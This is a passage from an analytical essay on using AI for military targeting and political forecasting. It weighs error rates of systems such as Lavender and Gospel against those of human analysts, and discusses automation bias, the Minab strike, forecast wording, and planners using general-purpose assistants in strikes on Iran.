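Maven's spread counts somewhat against this pessimism. Lindsay advised armies to prepare for disappointment, but within a few years much of the American military was using Maven daily, for targeting as well as paperwork. He could reply that targeting is one of the most bureaucratic parts of war, with fixed categories and approval steps. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless he specifies beforehand which tasks count as orderly. The same article makes a prediction that is easier to refute, that adversaries will move a conflict into situations an army's AI was not trained for. Iran's pressure on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz fits this prediction, though Iran had threatened the strait long before anyone used AI to choose targets.

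### Does AI add complexity of its own?

Assaad and Williams argue that decision-support systems make decisions to use force more complex in three ways. First, the parts interact, so an error in one can spread to others. Going from 10 components to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Second, users often can't tell how the software reached its output. Third, the systems and the data change quickly, so a recommendation may combine information from different dates without anyone noticing.

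The Minab strike fits the last point, since a label from years earlier ended up in a target list that software helped to compile in minutes. But the analyst's 2019 note got lost between two ordinary databases, and software that searched both might have found it. After the strike, Palantir added tools for rechecking old intelligence, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. AI can therefore remove some complexity as well as add it, and nobody has measured the net effect. Assaad and Williams reason from an imagined system, and they know of no AI system that governments use directly in deciding whether to go to war.

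Their more convincing point is that nobody can test such a system realistically before the crisis it is meant for. The computer scientist David Parnas made the same objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Programmers had to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle. Parnas was writing about older software, but improving the models doesn't make a realistic test possible.

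### Compared with which humans?

The best reply to all these critics is that people make such mistakes too. Barnea's forecast was wrong, and the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without AI in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an Israeli opinion piece in which Amy Neustein defends Lavender on similar grounds. She argues that human analysts also have biases, and that purely manual targeting might have pushed the army towards less precise methods because there were hostages in Gaza and foreign governments were pressing for a shorter war.

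A tool should be compared with the commanders and analysts an army actually has, and LLM forecasters that match superforecasters would probably forecast better than many of them. But some human forecasts about Iran were good. American intelligence thought regime change unlikely, and Israeli and American officials doubted Mossad's plan. Leaders chose the forecast they liked, and they could do the same with forecasts from several AI systems.

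No published figure shows how often human analysts were wrong about the same sort of people, so nobody outside the army can say whether Lavender's 10% error rate was an improvement. The army could find out by testing analysts and the software on the same old cases, in which later evidence had settled who was a member.

Software with a lower error rate than people could still make more errors if it produces many more targets. A former Israeli military chief said that the army went from producing 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day with Gospel. If people were wrong about 20% of their targets, the software were wrong about 10%, and the army struck them all, mistaken strikes would rise from ten a year to ten a day.

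*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) goes further, arguing that AI may devise strategies that are better than any commander's but that people will reject because they can't understand them. It points to AlphaGo, which beat a champion at Go with a move that experts first took for a mistake. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself. Nobody has a simulator of Iranian politics accurate enough to train a program this way.

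One proposed safeguard is to act only when several independently built systems agree. But agreement is reassuring only if the systems use different evidence. If they all rely on the database that listed the Minab school as a military site, they will all repeat its errors.

### Automation bias and the wording of forecasts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it contradicts one's own judgement. Probasco and colleagues describe people's deference to algorithms as well documented, and cite research in which AI explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. This finding matters for language models because they can generate a plausible justification that has little to do with how they reached an answer.

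People don't always defer to AI. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated to act on AI recommendations and slowed down to question them. Workload may explain the difference from Lavender, since an officer with hundreds of names to approve has more reason to accept the software's output without questioning it than leaders facing one momentous choice. But the reports on Lavender and Minab aren't experiments, so they can't show whether the same officers would have checked a list from human colleagues more carefully.

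Different wording might help. Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that unrest followed the same signs in 90% of past cases to "a 90% chance of an uprising". Their wording invites questions about those cases. A useful warning about Iran might have read: "Unrest followed these signs within eight weeks in nine of ten cases, but none of the ten countries was under foreign attack." This would have shown a commander why the 90% might not apply.

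Probasco and colleagues offer this as advice and cite no experiment on whether it improves decisions. A hurried commander may read both versions as 90%. The past frequency can also mislead if analysts tried hundreds of combinations of signs and reported the one that fitted best. Some decisions need a probability for the present case, so somebody still has to judge how far the old cases apply.

### Assistants with no clear limits

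A general-purpose language model makes it easier to move from narrow questions to political ones, because users can ask both with the same tool. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes Claude's role in Maven as helping planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. A senior Pentagon official said that American forces also used xAI's Grok in the strikes, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Neither report shows that planners asked these models for political forecasts.

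A planner using an AI model could easily move from military questions to political ones. The planner could ask which air-defence sites lie within 50 kilometres of a flight path, then which of them to hit first, and then which strikes would do most to turn Iran's officers against the regime. A map and a list of radar ranges can settle the first question. The second depends on the aims of the operation, and the third on what thousands of officers expect each other to do. The model would answer all three in the same confident prose, and testing its answer to the first would not show whether its answer to the third is reliable.

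An army could have the software state what kind of evidence supports each answer, and send questions about people's reactions to political analysts. It could also log the questions, since a commander who has approved an assistant for mapping may not know that his staff use it to predict riots. The limits in dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration would not have stopped a planner from asking Claude whether Iranians would rise up. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the administration responded by ordering agencies to stop using the company's technology within six months.
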